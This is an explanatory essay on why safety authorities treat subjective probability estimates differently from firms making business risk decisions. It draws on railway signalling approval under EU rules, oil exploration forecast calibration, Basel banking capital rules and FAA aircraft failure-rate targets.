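# Subjective probabilities in business risk decisions and in safety approval

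## How does a business risk decision differ from a safety approval?

A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a person believes a claim, given what that person knows. Companies act on such numbers whenever they decide what to build, insure or postpone. But in safety approval, where a public authority decides whether a railway signalling system, an aircraft or a nuclear reactor may operate, the authority often rejects probabilities based on expert belief, or gives them little weight, and asks for other evidence. Engineers, statisticians and philosophers disagree about whether this is reasonable.

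Suppose a railway company can spend £400,000 on a backup for its ticketing system, which would prevent a serious outage costing £3 million in lost sales and refunds. The backup pays for itself if the chance of such an outage during its lifetime is above 400,000/3,000,000, or about 13%. The head of IT has no long record of serious outages, but knows the system well and puts the chance at about 20%. The company buys the backup based on this estimate, and nobody outside the company has to agree with it.

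Now the same company wants to run trains under a new signalling system. Its engineers are 99% sure that the software contains no mistake that could send two trains onto the same stretch of track. They may know signalling far better than the head of IT knows ticketing, but they cannot open the line just because they are 99% sure. The company is now an applicant, which means it must ask for approval and supply the evidence. A safety authority, which is a public body or an assessor acting for it, must accept that evidence before the system may operate. The company submits a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

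In *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (2017), Jens Braband of the signalling manufacturer Siemens briefly contrasts the two. An economic risk assessment is meant to find the best solution under uncertainty. A safety risk assessment concerns people's lives and health, and a safety authority has to accept it. Braband says this makes subjective probabilities hard to handle in approval. He doesn't explain why, because his main subject is IT security, so the reasons have to come from other sources. His contrast also combines what the assessment is for, who gets hurt if it is wrong, and whose agreement it needs, although these can vary independently.

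### Aim, harm and consent

A commercial assessment compares options, and it can identify the better one even when a probability estimate is poor. For example, the backup is the better buy whether the chance of an outage is 15% or 40%. A safety assessment has to show that the remaining risk in one particular system is acceptable, so it needs a risk acceptance criterion, the rule or number used to make that judgment.

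In Britain, at least, this difference in aim is smaller than it sounds. Railway companies there have a legal duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Jack (2017), in *Railway industry guidance on managing risks*, traces this test to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which weighed the risk against the cost of averting it. A company may decline a safety measure only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. To compare them, the industry valued each death that a measure prevents on average at about £1.6 million. A measure that costs £2 million and prevents one death therefore fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the company may still have to adopt it, because £2 million is not clearly grossly disproportionate to £1.6 million. Professionals have to judge such cases, taking into account how uncertain the estimates are.

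So safety decisions also involve weighing and personal judgement, but the law gives extra weight to safety. Both kinds of decision can use much the same tools. The Rail Safety and Standards Board, a British rail industry body, publishes a framework called *Taking Safe Decisions*, which Ben Gilmartin recommends for both business and safety decisions in *Is there a balance between safety and costs?* He also warns that a company will find it extremely hard to justify making safety worse to save money, a concern that does not arise in the ticketing case.

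Cost-benefit analysis does not always determine safety decisions either. Jack reports that the British government made a form of train protection compulsory in 1999, although an analysis did not support the view that companies' existing duty already required it. Companies may also spend more on safety than the law requires, to protect their reputation or because they dislike a particular risk. Jack classes this as a commercial decision that does not affect what the law requires.

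The question of who gets hurt separates ticketing from signalling more sharply. Hermansson and Hansson, two philosophers who work on risk, distinguish three roles in any risk decision: the people who decide, the people who benefit and the people exposed to the harm. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026), in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*, apply this model to nuclear power and list the seven questions that go with it. Several bear directly on approval:

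- How far do the exposed people benefit from the risk?
- How far did they decide on it themselves?
- Do they have all the relevant information about it?
- Does the decision-maker benefit from other people's exposure?

In the ticketing case the company fills all three roles, although passengers who cannot buy a ticket also lose some time. In the signalling case the company decides and collects the fares, while passengers and train crew face the danger. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, calls the roles distinct but compatible, so they can overlap. Passengers also benefit from signalling, because it gets them where they are going, but they did not choose the system and cannot inspect its software.

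Multiplying probabilities by harms leaves out whether a risk is imposed fairly. The entry *Risk* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2007) compares exposing one person to a 90% chance of death with exposing a hundred people to a 1% chance each. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 1.0 in the second, so a rule that minimises expected deaths favours exposing the one person, and many people would object that this is unfair. As one remedy, the entry considers giving everyone a provisional right not to bear risks that others create. The right must often be overridden, or nobody could drive through a town. Overriding it is easier to justify when people exchange risks and benefits on fair terms. If passengers have such a right, the railway owes them a justification for its signalling that it does not owe anyone for its ticketing budget.

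Braband's two situations differ most plainly over consent. A company can ignore other people who think its head of IT is wrong about outages, but it cannot ignore the safety authority, which examines a signalling system on behalf of passengers who cannot each examine it themselves. The two kinds of decision need not fall to separate regulators. The Office of Rail and Road's report *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (2025) notes that the office is both the safety regulator and the economic regulator of Britain's railways.

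### What the number means

Both decisions can start from the same questions. In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, a talk to the Society for Risk Analysis, Stan Kaplan (1997) broke "What is the risk?" into three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The second question is ambiguous because people use the word "probability" in several senses, of which Kaplan distinguished three.

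Statisticians often use "probability" to mean a frequency, which is how often an event happens in a long run of similar cases. Anyone can estimate a frequency by counting, because it is a fact about the world. Bayesians use the word to mean a person's degree of confidence, which is called subjective probability. Mathematicians study the formal rules that probabilities obey, and can do so without deciding which of the two the numbers describe.

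Some questions call for probability as a frequency, and others for probability as a degree of confidence. When railways have used thousands of relays of one type for decades, an assessor can recompute the failure frequency from maintenance records. A single mission to Mars has no such record, so its probability of success can only express how confident someone is. Kaplan prefers a format that combines the two. A new type of relay will have some failure frequency in service, but nobody knows it yet, so an engineer assigns degrees of confidence to the possible frequencies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes the same practical distinction between failure frequencies from long, well-documented experience of a component and experts' estimates for a new one.

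"Subjective" suggests taste or whim, and Kaplan blamed the word for two centuries of needless quarrelling. In his account the evidence determines the number, by way of Bayes' theorem:

p(A|E) = p(A) × p(E|A) / p(E)

In Bayes' theorem, A is a claim and E is a piece of evidence. The prior, p(A), is the probability a person gives the claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior, p(A|E), is the revised probability afterwards. The theorem multiplies the prior by p(E|A), the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, and divides by p(E), the overall probability of the evidence.

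Suppose an engineer gives a prior of 0.9 to the claim that the signalling software has no dangerous mistake. The software then passes a set of tests. Software without a dangerous mistake would certainly pass, and software with one would pass with probability 0.3. The overall probability of a pass was 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93, so the posterior is 0.9/0.93, or about 0.97. If the engineer reported 0.8 or 0.999 instead, they would be breaking the rules of probability, and an opponent could exploit the inconsistency in a series of bets.

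A second engineer, who started at 0.5, arrives at 0.5/0.65, or about 0.77, from the same tests. Kaplan's reply, which comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, is that two reasoners with the same total background knowledge must give the same probabilities, so the two engineers must know different things. Nozer Singpurwalla (2008), in *On the Quantification of Uncertainty and Enhancing Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, takes the opposite view, which goes back to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Singpurwalla holds that a subjective probability is personal. It can differ between people, and it can change over time in one person, even without new information, if that person's psychological disposition shifts.

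Kaplan's view implies that the engineers could in principle settle their difference by pooling what they know, while Singpurwalla's allows that they might still disagree after pooling everything. The dispute matters less to a safety authority than to philosophers, because the authority can expect disagreement on either view. It will rarely have all the applicant's background knowledge, since a file cannot contain everything an engineer learns in thirty years of working with signalling.

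A single probability also doesn't show epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and includes doubt about whether a safety argument is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a factory with three safety valves, each with a 1/1,000 probability of failure. Multiplying these probabilities gives a one-in-a-billion chance that all three fail together. This calculation wrongly assumes that the valves fail independently, when one fire in the hall or one error repeated during maintenance can disable all three. Hansson (2004) argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that experts who give exact probabilities have been wrong before, and that a rational decision-maker allows for them being wrong again.

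Software adds another difficulty because it can contain systematic faults, which are mistakes in specification, design or code that cause failure whenever their trigger occurs. A worn relay or a broken wire, by contrast, fails at random. If a certain sequence of commands makes the signalling program clear two conflicting routes, it will do so every time that sequence arrives, and so will a spare computer running the same program. Counting broken parts gives no estimate of how many such mistakes remain. Attackers deliberately look for these mistakes, which is one reason Braband avoided calculating a probability of attack in railway security.

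### Three complaints

There are three main objections to using subjective probabilities in safety approval. One is that nobody can check them against data. Jack observes that train collisions are too rare to provide much data, and that similar collisions can have very different outcomes. The accident at Ladbroke Grove killed 31 people, while the one at Southall killed 7. Data from small trials do not solve this problem. Kaplan discusses a laboratory test in which none of a hundred mice falls ill. This result all but rules out an illness rate of one in ten, because its probability at that rate would be about 0.00003. But it barely distinguishes a rate of one in ten thousand from one in a million, because it is about 99% probable at the first rate and almost certain at the second. Safety claims usually concern rates this low.

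Competent people also give different numbers, as the two engineers did with 0.97 and 0.77. An authority that accepts one of these figures has to say why it rejected the other. Singpurwalla favours subjective probability but concedes that many people object to its routine use, most strongly in public policy, where some sense of objectivity is essential. He recommends also using frequency methods wherever hard data exist, to check the Bayesian results. That helps with relays and valves, but there may be no such data for a systematic fault in new software.

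The last complaint is that the number comes from the party that wants the approval. The last of Hermansson and Hansson's seven questions is whether the decision-maker benefits from other people's exposure, and Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand read it as a test of trustworthiness. A head of IT has a reason to estimate the chance of an outage carefully, because a mistake wastes the company's own money. But an applicant that understates the chance of a collision gets its line open sooner, and passengers carry the extra risk. This can happen without anyone lying, since engineers who have spent years on a system may sincerely overrate it. The applicant also writes the test reports and has the same interest in those, but an authority can repeat a test or recount the entries in a failure log. It has no comparable way to check how confident an engineer ought to be.

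## Why can a firm act on its own probability estimates?

A company that decides for itself only needs a sensible way to choose what to do based on what it believes. It does not have to prove that its confidence is justified. A standard method in decision theory is subjective expected utility, which the statistician Leonard Savage set out in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954. The decision theorists Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020) still call Savage's derivation the "crowning glory" of their field, a phrase they take from David Kreps.

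### One set of beliefs, one set of values

The decision-maker lists the possible states of the world, such as "the system fails" and "the system does not fail", and the available acts, such as buying protection or going without. Each act has an outcome in each state. The decision-maker gives every state a subjective probability and every outcome a utility, a number that measures how much they want it, and then picks the act f with the highest value of

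U(f) = Σ p(s) × u(f(s))

Here p(s) is the probability of state s, and u(f(s)) is the utility of the outcome of act f in that state. The sum is over all states.

Savage derived people's probabilities and utilities together from axioms about their preferences between acts. *On rereading Savage* (2021) traces the idea back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s, who took money as the measure of value and derived a person's probabilities from the bets that person would accept. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later took the probabilities as given and derived the utilities. According to one of Savage's axioms, the sure-thing principle, a company that would buy protection if it knew demand would rise, and would also buy it if it knew demand would not rise, should buy it without knowing. Anyone whose preferences satisfy all the axioms chooses as if they had a single probability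 for each state and a single utility for each outcome.

The axioms require only consistency. One manager can put the chance of an outage at 1% and another at 50%, and both can satisfy every axiom. Each can use the theory to decide what to do given their own beliefs, but it gives neither a reason to adopt the other's. A company fits the theory only if someone in it has the authority to settle on one set of probabilities.

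Even a single decision-maker does not have to follow the theory. In experiments, many people break Savage's axioms, and some theorists let a decision-maker hold several priors at once. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, argues that an expected-utility analysis is only an argument by analogy with a gambler's decision in a pure game of chance. The analogy is sometimes convincing, but sometimes a different argument is better.

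The economist Frank Knight drew a distinction between risk and uncertainty that seems to count against treating business decisions as gambles. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" only for cases where the distribution of outcomes in a group of similar instances is known, by calculation or from statistics. A fire insurer with records of thousands of houses faces risk in this sense. He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group because the situation is close to unique, as when a company launches a new product. He thought that opinions about such situations guide most of what people do.

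Knight thought the distinction between risk and uncertainty made no practical difference to someone facing an isolated case. Such a person turns an opinion into something like "so many successes in so many trials" and treats it like any other probability. Readers often miss this and take Knight to mean that probabilities have no place under uncertainty. In Knight's account, uncertainty takes away the assurance that errors will cancel out over many cases. He also wrote that people's confidence is largely independent of the true value of their judgement, and that they tend to believe in their own luck.

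### A threshold instead of a precise number

As with the ticketing backup, a company can often choose well without a precise estimate. Suppose protection against an outage costs £2 million, and an outage would cost £50 million. If the protection works completely, it is worth buying when the probability of an outage is above 2/50, or 0.04. One analyst puts the probability at 0.06 and another at 0.30. Their estimates differ fivefold, but both are above 0.04, so both analysts recommend buying.

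The company may still choose wrongly. The true probability here is the frequency of outages among companies with similar systems. The table shows the expected cost of each choice and how much the company loses on average by choosing the worse one.

| True probability | Expected cost without protection | Cost with protection | Price of the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £0 | £2m | £2m |
| 0.02 | £1m | £2m | £1m |
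| 0.04 | £2m | £2m | £0 |
| 0.06 | £3m | £2m | £1m |
| 0.30 | £15m | £2m | £13m |

A small error in the estimate leads to the wrong choice only when the true probability is close to the threshold, where the two choices have almost the same expected cost. A company that buys protection it did not need wastes at most £2 million, while wrongly going without it can cost as much as £48 million if the outage was certain. A company that can't tell which side of the threshold it is on therefore has some reason to buy.

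These sums treat every pound as equally important, which is unrealistic if an outage could nearly ruin the company. Savage's utilities can account for this. Suppose the company has £60 million of capital and regards each halving of its capital as equally bad, so that falling from £60 million to £30 million is as bad as falling from £30 million to £15 million. Its utility is then the logarithm of its capital. An outage would leave it with £10 million, so the threshold probability for buying protection is ln(60/58)/ln(60/10), or about 0.019. The company should now buy protection even at a probability of 0.03, where the expected loss of £1.5 million is less than the price. No outsider has to approve this caution, because the company is mostly protecting its own money, although customers also suffer in an outage and creditors lose money if the company goes bankrupt.

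Oil companies face the same kind of problem when they decide whether to drill. Peel's *Prospect risk, pot odds and efficient drill or no-drill decision making* borrows a method from professional poker players. If a dry well costs c and a successful one brings a net reward of r, drilling breaks even when the chance of success is c/(r + c). In one example, a dry well costs $100 million and a successful one brings a net reward of $250 million, so the break-even chance is 100/350, or about 0.29. The geologists estimate the chance of success at 0.40 and think further work could move this to 0.35 or 0.45. Both figures are above break-even, so more study is unlikely to change the decision to drill.

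Peel calls the chance of success a subjective probability and says managers feel uneasy about spending hundreds of millions of dollars based on such a "soft" number. They may order more studies until the lease runs out, which amounts to deciding not to drill. In his experience, geologists can argue at length over whether a chance is 0.25 or 0.30 but readily agree that it is well above 0.15. He says a rough estimate like this can be enough only when the terms of the decision are fixed. A company bidding against others for a lease has to choose how much to offer, so a more precise estimate is worth paying for.

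A risk acceptance criterion in safety is also a threshold, so a rough estimate could in principle be enough. The authority would still need a way to tell whether the estimate was on the right side of the threshold.

### Many decisions and visible results

Companies also rarely risk all their money on one estimate. Suppose an oil company can pay for the whole of one well, or for a tenth of each of ten similar wells in different places, and each well has a 35% chance of success. The chance of finding nothing is 65% with one well, but only about 1.3% (0.65 to the power of 10) with ten, if their outcomes are independent. The expected return is the same in both cases. Knight called this grouping of cases "consolidation", and noted that spreading a loss over many people also makes it easier to bear. Shareholders in a large company both group cases and share losses.

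Peel, citing the economist Paul Samuelson, adds that a single well with a good enough expected value is worth drilling even if the company has no others. Drilling many wells isn't strictly necessary, but it makes a bad outcome easier to survive. It doesn't protect against biased estimates, because if the same team overrated all ten wells and the true chance at each is 15%, the company has spread its money over ten bad investments. In *Contributions to risk management*, Langdalen accepts that investors with a portfolio can rationally use expected values, but warns that safety decisions need to give more weight to uncertainty than expected values do.

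Companies can limit the damage from a poor estimate by stopping. After three dry wells in an area, an oil company can give up its licence and lose no more than it has already spent. It can also learn from the results, but only slowly, because it takes more than a few wells to show whether the estimates were any good. Oil & Gas Journal's *Great Expectations* attributes two discoveries from three wells, each with an estimated 25% chance of success, to luck rather than skill. If the estimates were exactly right, at least two of the three wells would succeed about 16% of the time.

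Oil exploration supplies such sets. In Norwegian waters alone, companies completed 40 exploration wells and made 21 discoveries in 2025, according to the Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Exploration*. Each well shows within months whether there was oil or gas, so companies can compare geologists' probabilities with outcomes, which is seldom possible for serious accidents.

### How accurate are the oil companies?

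This comparison tests calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes. If geologists are well calibrated, about 30% of the wells to which they give a 30% chance will find oil or gas. In a 2022 study in *Natural Resources Research*, Milkov found that companies in Mexico were far from this. They gave 80 wells an average chance of 35%, which implied about 28 discoveries, and they made 46. If the estimates had been right, a result at least that good would have had a probability of about 0.0015%. The study also compares Mexico with earlier results from two other countries:

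| Country and period | Wells | Average forecast chance | Actual success rate | Volume found, as a share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 1990–2002 | 300 | 29% | 45% | 55% |
| Netherlands, 2005–2018 | 126 | 53% | 64% | 70% |
| Mexico, 2019–2021 | 80 | 35% | 58% | 89% |

In all three countries, companies underestimated their chances of finding something and overestimated the total volume. The Mexican total, which covers 71 of the wells, came close to the forecast only because large errors cancelled out. One discovery was about 12 times larger than expected, and another about 190 times smaller.

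The companies still ranked their prospects in roughly the right order. Of the wells they rated above 35%, 74% succeeded, compared with 46% of those rated lower. This ranking helps a company choose between wells, but the company can still misjudge whether to drill at all. The lower-rated Mexican wells had an average forecast of 25%, which is below the break-even chance of 0.29 in Peel's example, so a company that believed the forecast would refuse to drill. At the actual success rate of 46%, the well would have had an expected value of 0.46 × 250 − 0.54 × 100, or $61 million. If the company had also overestimated the reward by a factor of two, the expected value would shrink to about $3.5 million, and refusing would have cost it little. The company would probably never find out whether the well would have succeeded, because it would not have drilled it.

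The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Exploration look-back analyses* report similar biases. For wells drilled in 1990–97, companies overestimated the size of discoveries by an average factor of 2.5. In 2007–16 the factor was 1.4 for oil and 2.1 for gas, but the directorate had changed its counting method, so the figures for the two periods are not strictly comparable. Companies also gave a range that should have contained the true size 80% of the time. It contained 58% of the oil discoveries and 47% of the gas discoveries. Most of the discoveries outside the range were smaller than its lower limit.

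The directorate also looked at the estimates in companies' licence applications, which it suspected might be influenced by the companies' wish to win the licences. These estimates were too high by an average factor of 2.2, no worse than the 2.5 for estimates made just before drilling. The two figures come from different sets of wells, so comparing them doesn't rule out such an influence. But they suggest that much of the optimism doesn't come from trying to impress an authority. Some of it may come from geologists who want their own managers to approve a well. Milkov mentions many anecdotes about this, but no published proof.

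ExxonMobil's record looks better. Rudolph and Goulding, in *Benchmarking exploration predictions and performance using 20+ yr of drilling results*, compared the company's forecasts with its results from 1994 to 2015. They found the forecasts of both the chances of success and the volumes unbiased overall, although individual volume forecasts were often far off. *Managing Uncertainties for Exploration Success* reports that the company's geological success rate was about 50% over some 550 wells, close to what it had predicted. Goulding worked for ExxonMobil, and Milkov's study is generally sceptical of companies' favourable accounts of their own forecasting. Still, a company can compare its forecasts with results, and it has a strong reason to do so. An article from AAPG, the American petroleum geologists' association, recommends doing this regularly and bringing in outside reviewers, because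 persistent overestimation can put a company out of business.

Companies can keep drilling with estimates that are often biased because many of the errors don't change the decision, and the company itself bears the loss from most of those that do. Knight thought that economic life rests on a similar assumption, that people predict better when they themselves gain or lose by the results. He added that this was open to some doubt, and the drilling records give that doubt some support.

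### When a bank's supervisor needs the number

Unlike safety approval, the decisions so far put money at risk instead of lives, and no authority has to accept the estimate. In banking, these two differences can be separated. An outage in a bank's payment system is an example of operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people and systems or from external events. A bank can use its own estimate to decide whether to buy a backup. But supervisors also require it to hold capital against such losses, and whatever figure sets that requirement needs their acceptance.

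For some years, supervisors let banks calculate their capital for operational risk with their own models, which combined data and judgement. This was called the advanced measurement approach. Euromoney's *What is operational risk and how was it addressed?* says that it needed more judgement by the bank, and so more oversight by supervisors, than the other two methods then available. In March 2016 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, proposed abolishing the approach. The Basel Committee (2016) called this kind of modelling "unduly complex" for setting capital requirements, and said that the results varied too much between banks and had left some with too little capital. The consultation page for the Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) adds that the variation had eroded confidence in banks' capital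 ratios.

The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) confirmed the change and gave further reasons. Banks had difficulty using internal models to predict losses such as misconduct fines, which were very large after the financial crisis. The Committee also said that internal models, including those for other risks, should in principle measure risk more accurately than a standard formula, but that a bank has an incentive to make the risk look small when it uses its own model to set its minimum capital.

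People make much the same complaints about subjective probabilities in safety approval, although nobody's life was at stake here. Disagreement between estimates matters more for setting a capital requirement than it did for deciding on the backup. Analysts who put the chance of a £50 million outage at 0.06 and 0.30 both recommend the backup, but their expected losses are £3 million and £15 million. If the capital requirement depends on such figures, two banks with the same system can have very different requirements.

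The replacement formula multiplies a measure of the bank's income, which rises with its size, by a factor based on its losses over the past ten years. A supervisor can check both from records. The formula is crude, though. For example, a bank that replaces an unreliable payment system will probably lose less in future, but the change won't lower its requirement until its loss record improves. *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach* (Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope, 2016) tested the 2016 proposal and found that it did not respond properly to changes in a bank's risk. *Standardized Measurement Approach (SMA) vs Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2025) makes the same criticism and adds that the formula is unstable. The final version let national authorities decide whether to use banks' loss data, as ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* notes. Without those data,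 the requirement depends on income alone.

*Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reports that banks planned to reuse their models for "Pillar 2", the part of the rules under which a bank assesses its own capital needs and its supervisor reviews the assessment. In such a review, the supervisor can question one bank's assumptions without having to treat the result as comparable with every other bank's.

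The Committee still allows some internal models for minimum requirements. Banks may use their own estimates of the risk that customers fail to repay retail loans, subject to minimum values for some inputs. They may no longer use internal models for shares, and the Committee says that types of loan that rarely default cannot be modelled reliably. A large bank sees many retail borrowers default each year, which probably makes its retail estimates much easier to check. The Committee also limits how much a bank can reduce its minimum capital by using internal models. The bank's total risk-weighted assets, which determine that minimum, cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard methods would give. If those methods give £100 billion and the bank's models give £60 billion, the bank has to use £72.5 billion.

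An authority may therefore refuse a company's own probabilities even when no lives are at risk, and companies that need an authority's acceptance sometimes get it. In banking, refusals were concentrated where losses were hard to predict or defaults were rare, which left supervisors little to check an interested party's estimate against. Banking still resembles safety, and mostly differs from the ticketing and drilling examples, in that depositors and taxpayers may have to bear part of the loss when a bank holds too little capital and fails.

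## What must an applicant show a safety authority?

Bank supervisors mostly accepted a bank's own estimates where they could check them against records. Under the safety rules for trains and aircraft, an applicant has to supply particular kinds of evidence, but mostly doesn't have to say how sure it is that its system is safe. For parts that wear out or break at random, the evidence can be a failure rate. For systematic faults, such as mistakes in software, it is usually a record of how carefully the applicant developed and checked the system.

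### Three routes for a railway

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), a company that wants to change the railway, for example by installing new signalling, first decides whether the change is significant for safety. Unless a national rule settles this, the company uses expert judgement and six criteria: how bad a failure could credibly be, how novel the change is, how complex it is, whether anyone can monitor it afterwards, whether it is reversible, and how it adds to other recent changes. If the company concludes that the change is not significant, it only has to document its reasons.

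In *CSM Review vision document*, written for the EU Agency for Railways, Michiels and Spanhoff (2025) report that fewer than 5% of changes count as significant. They add that companies mainly try to show that a change is not significant instead of assessing its risks properly. Most of the regulation applies only to significant changes, so the applicant's qualitative judgement decides whether a change is subject to it.

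If the change is significant, the applicant lists the hazards and shows that the risk from each is acceptable. It can set aside hazards that experts judge to be "broadly acceptable", as long as it records them and gives reasons. It can use any of three methods to show that the remaining risks are acceptable, and the assessor may not tell it which to use.

One way to show that a risk is acceptable is to follow a code of practice, a written set of rules for controlling a particular hazard. The code must be widely recognised in the railway sector, or the applicant has to justify it to the assessor. Suppose an established standard describes how to wire a signal so that a broken cable turns it red. If the applicant follows the standard, the risk from broken cables counts as acceptable, and nobody has to estimate it.

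The applicant can also compare its system with a reference system that has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval today. The two systems need similar functions, interfaces, operating conditions and surroundings. Where they differ, the applicant must show that the new system is at least as safe. Someone has to judge whether the systems are similar enough. For example, if signalling has worked for twenty years on a rural line with two trains an hour, that may not show it would be safe on a suburban line with twenty trains an hour.

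Only hazards that neither of these routes covers need an explicit risk estimate, which can be in numbers, words or both. For failures of technical functions, the regulation has two numerical targets:

- If a failure could lead directly to an accident that typically kills several people, the applicant has to show that it happens at most once in a billion operating hours (10⁻⁹ per hour).
- If the accident would typically affect very few people but kill at least one, the limit is once in ten million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour).

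For a single piece of equipment that runs all the time, these rates mean one failure in about 114,000 years and one in about 1,140 years. An applicant that meets the target does not have to reduce the risk further. It can use a less strict target if a barrier outside the system, such as an operating rule, gives the same level of safety.

The European Commission added these targets in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015). It called them "design targets" instead of "risk acceptance criteria" to distinguish the risk of a technical system from operational risks and the railway's overall risk. A signalling computer can meet its target on a line that is dangerous for other reasons, such as poorly trained staff.

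Even for the computer, the applicant must control systematic faults as well as meet the numerical target. Its safety and quality processes for doing so must be "commensurate" with the target, as defined in recognised standards. These standards use assurance levels, which set how rigorous development and checking must be. In railway signalling they are called safety integrity levels (SILs) and run from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. The engineers who were 99% sure that their signalling software contained no dangerous mistake therefore have nowhere to enter that figure, and must instead show how they specified, wrote and tested the software.

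### Who has to prove what?

In railway safety approval, the burden of proof starts with the applicant. It has to identify the hazards, show that the system meets the resulting safety requirements, and declare in writing that all identified risks are under control. An independent assessor examines the process and the results. The applicant usually appoints this assessor, which can be part of the applicant's own organisation if it meets the requirements for competence and independence. The applicant may reject the assessor's conclusions, but it has to document why.

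When a national safety authority decides whether to authorise a vehicle or a part of the railway such as its signalling, it has to accept a properly supported declaration from the applicant. It can ask for extra checks or risk analyses only if it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. An official cannot demand more evidence just because they feel less confident than the applicant, so the regulation limits the use of the authority's subjective probabilities as well as the applicant's.

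This makes the quality of the independent assessment important. According to Michiels and Spanhoff, CER, which represents European railway companies, complains that assessors often concentrate on whether the applicant followed the method correctly and write too little about the results. CER suspects that assessors want to avoid responsibility for the outcome. In June 2026 a committee of EU member states backed a review of the common safety methods, including this one. According to the Swedish transport agency's meeting report, *Rapport från möte nr 109 i kommittén för driftskompatibilitet och säkerhet* (Transportstyrelsen, 2026), the review will cover the assessors' role and the line between significant and non-significant changes.

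### How precise is a risk estimate?

German railway engineers doubt that a risk analysis can distinguish a system that just meets a target of 10⁻⁹ from one that just misses it. *Risikoorientierte Beurteilung von potenziellen Sicherheitsmängeln* (Braband, de Stefano and Stutzbach, 2009) reports that experts agree that the results of quantitative risk analyses are right to an order of magnitude at best, because the underlying data and estimates are uncertain. On this view, an analysis that gives 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ failures per hour for one system and 2 × 10⁻⁹ for another cannot show that the first is safer, although only the first meets the European target.

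Under the European regulation, the results of an explicit risk estimate must be accurate enough to support a robust decision, and a minor change in the assumptions must not lead to significantly different safety requirements. An estimate that depends heavily on one expert's opinion could fail this test.

Braband and his colleagues, who worked for Siemens, describe a German method for dealing with suspected safety defects in signalling already in service. It uses rough numbers from the start. Switching the system off is not always the safe choice, because staff then have to use procedures that are less safe than the technology. The railway needs to decide quickly how long it can leave the defect in place.

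The engineers multiply a frequency they can estimate by the proportion of cases in which the other conditions for danger are present. Suppose a component fails once in 10 years, and the failure is dangerous only when a set of points is in a certain position, which is true about one time in ten. The dangerous state then occurs about once in 100 years. This has a value of 8 on a scale that runs from 0, for events that happen once in a million years, to 17, for daily events. Each step is a factor of about 3.2, the square root of 10, so if the engineers had estimated one time in seven instead, the result of once in 70 years would still be closest to 8. The value and the function's SIL determine how long the railway has to repair the defect, up to a maximum of 60 months.

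If no calculation or document supplies one of the numbers, three to five people meet and agree on a value. The method accepts this subjective probability, or frequency based on belief, but the value need only be rough, and the estimate is more cautious when information is missing. The value is also used to help decide how long an approved system can keep running with a known defect, not whether to approve a new system. Even so, five colleagues with similar training could agree on a wrong value.

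### Aircraft and the billion-hour target

Aviation authorities use the same figure of 10⁻⁹, but they connect it to a more detailed scale of harm. In the United States, an applicant seeking approval for a large passenger aircraft must show that the aircraft's systems comply with a rule, section 25.1309. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes one acceptable way to do this, but an applicant can propose another. If the FAA learns that following the guidance would not be enough in a particular case, it can ask for more evidence.

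The applicant first works out what could go wrong and how serious each "failure condition" would be. The more serious the condition, the rarer it has to be. Severity also normally determines the assurance level for any software involved. In aviation, these levels run from A, the strictest, to E.

| Failure condition | Effect | How rare it must be | Approximate limit per flight hour | Software level |
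|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No requirement | – | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | May be probable | – | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Crew cannot be relied on to cope, or a few people other than the crew suffer serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ | B |
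| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ | A |

The catastrophic limit comes partly from an arbitrary assumption. Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, explains that regulators started from a target of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all catastrophic system failures together. An applicant could check this only after analysing every system on the aircraft, so regulators assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions. They divided the target equally among these, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each.

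The FAA describes an extremely improbable condition as one that nobody expects to occur during the entire life of all aircraft of the type. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 50,000 hours, a condition exactly at the limit would occur 0.05 times on average, which fits the description. But if the type really had a hundred such conditions, the fleet would have about five catastrophes. With 200, the fleet could have ten, although each condition would still meet its own limit.

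No practical test programme could confirm a rate this low, so applicants calculate it from the failure rates of individual parts. Suppose an aircraft has two computers for a vital function, and each fails once in 100,000 flight hours. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the limit. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both, they fail together at a rate of about 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times too high. Applicants may have good records of how often each computer fails, but the proportion of failures with a shared cause is much harder to obtain.

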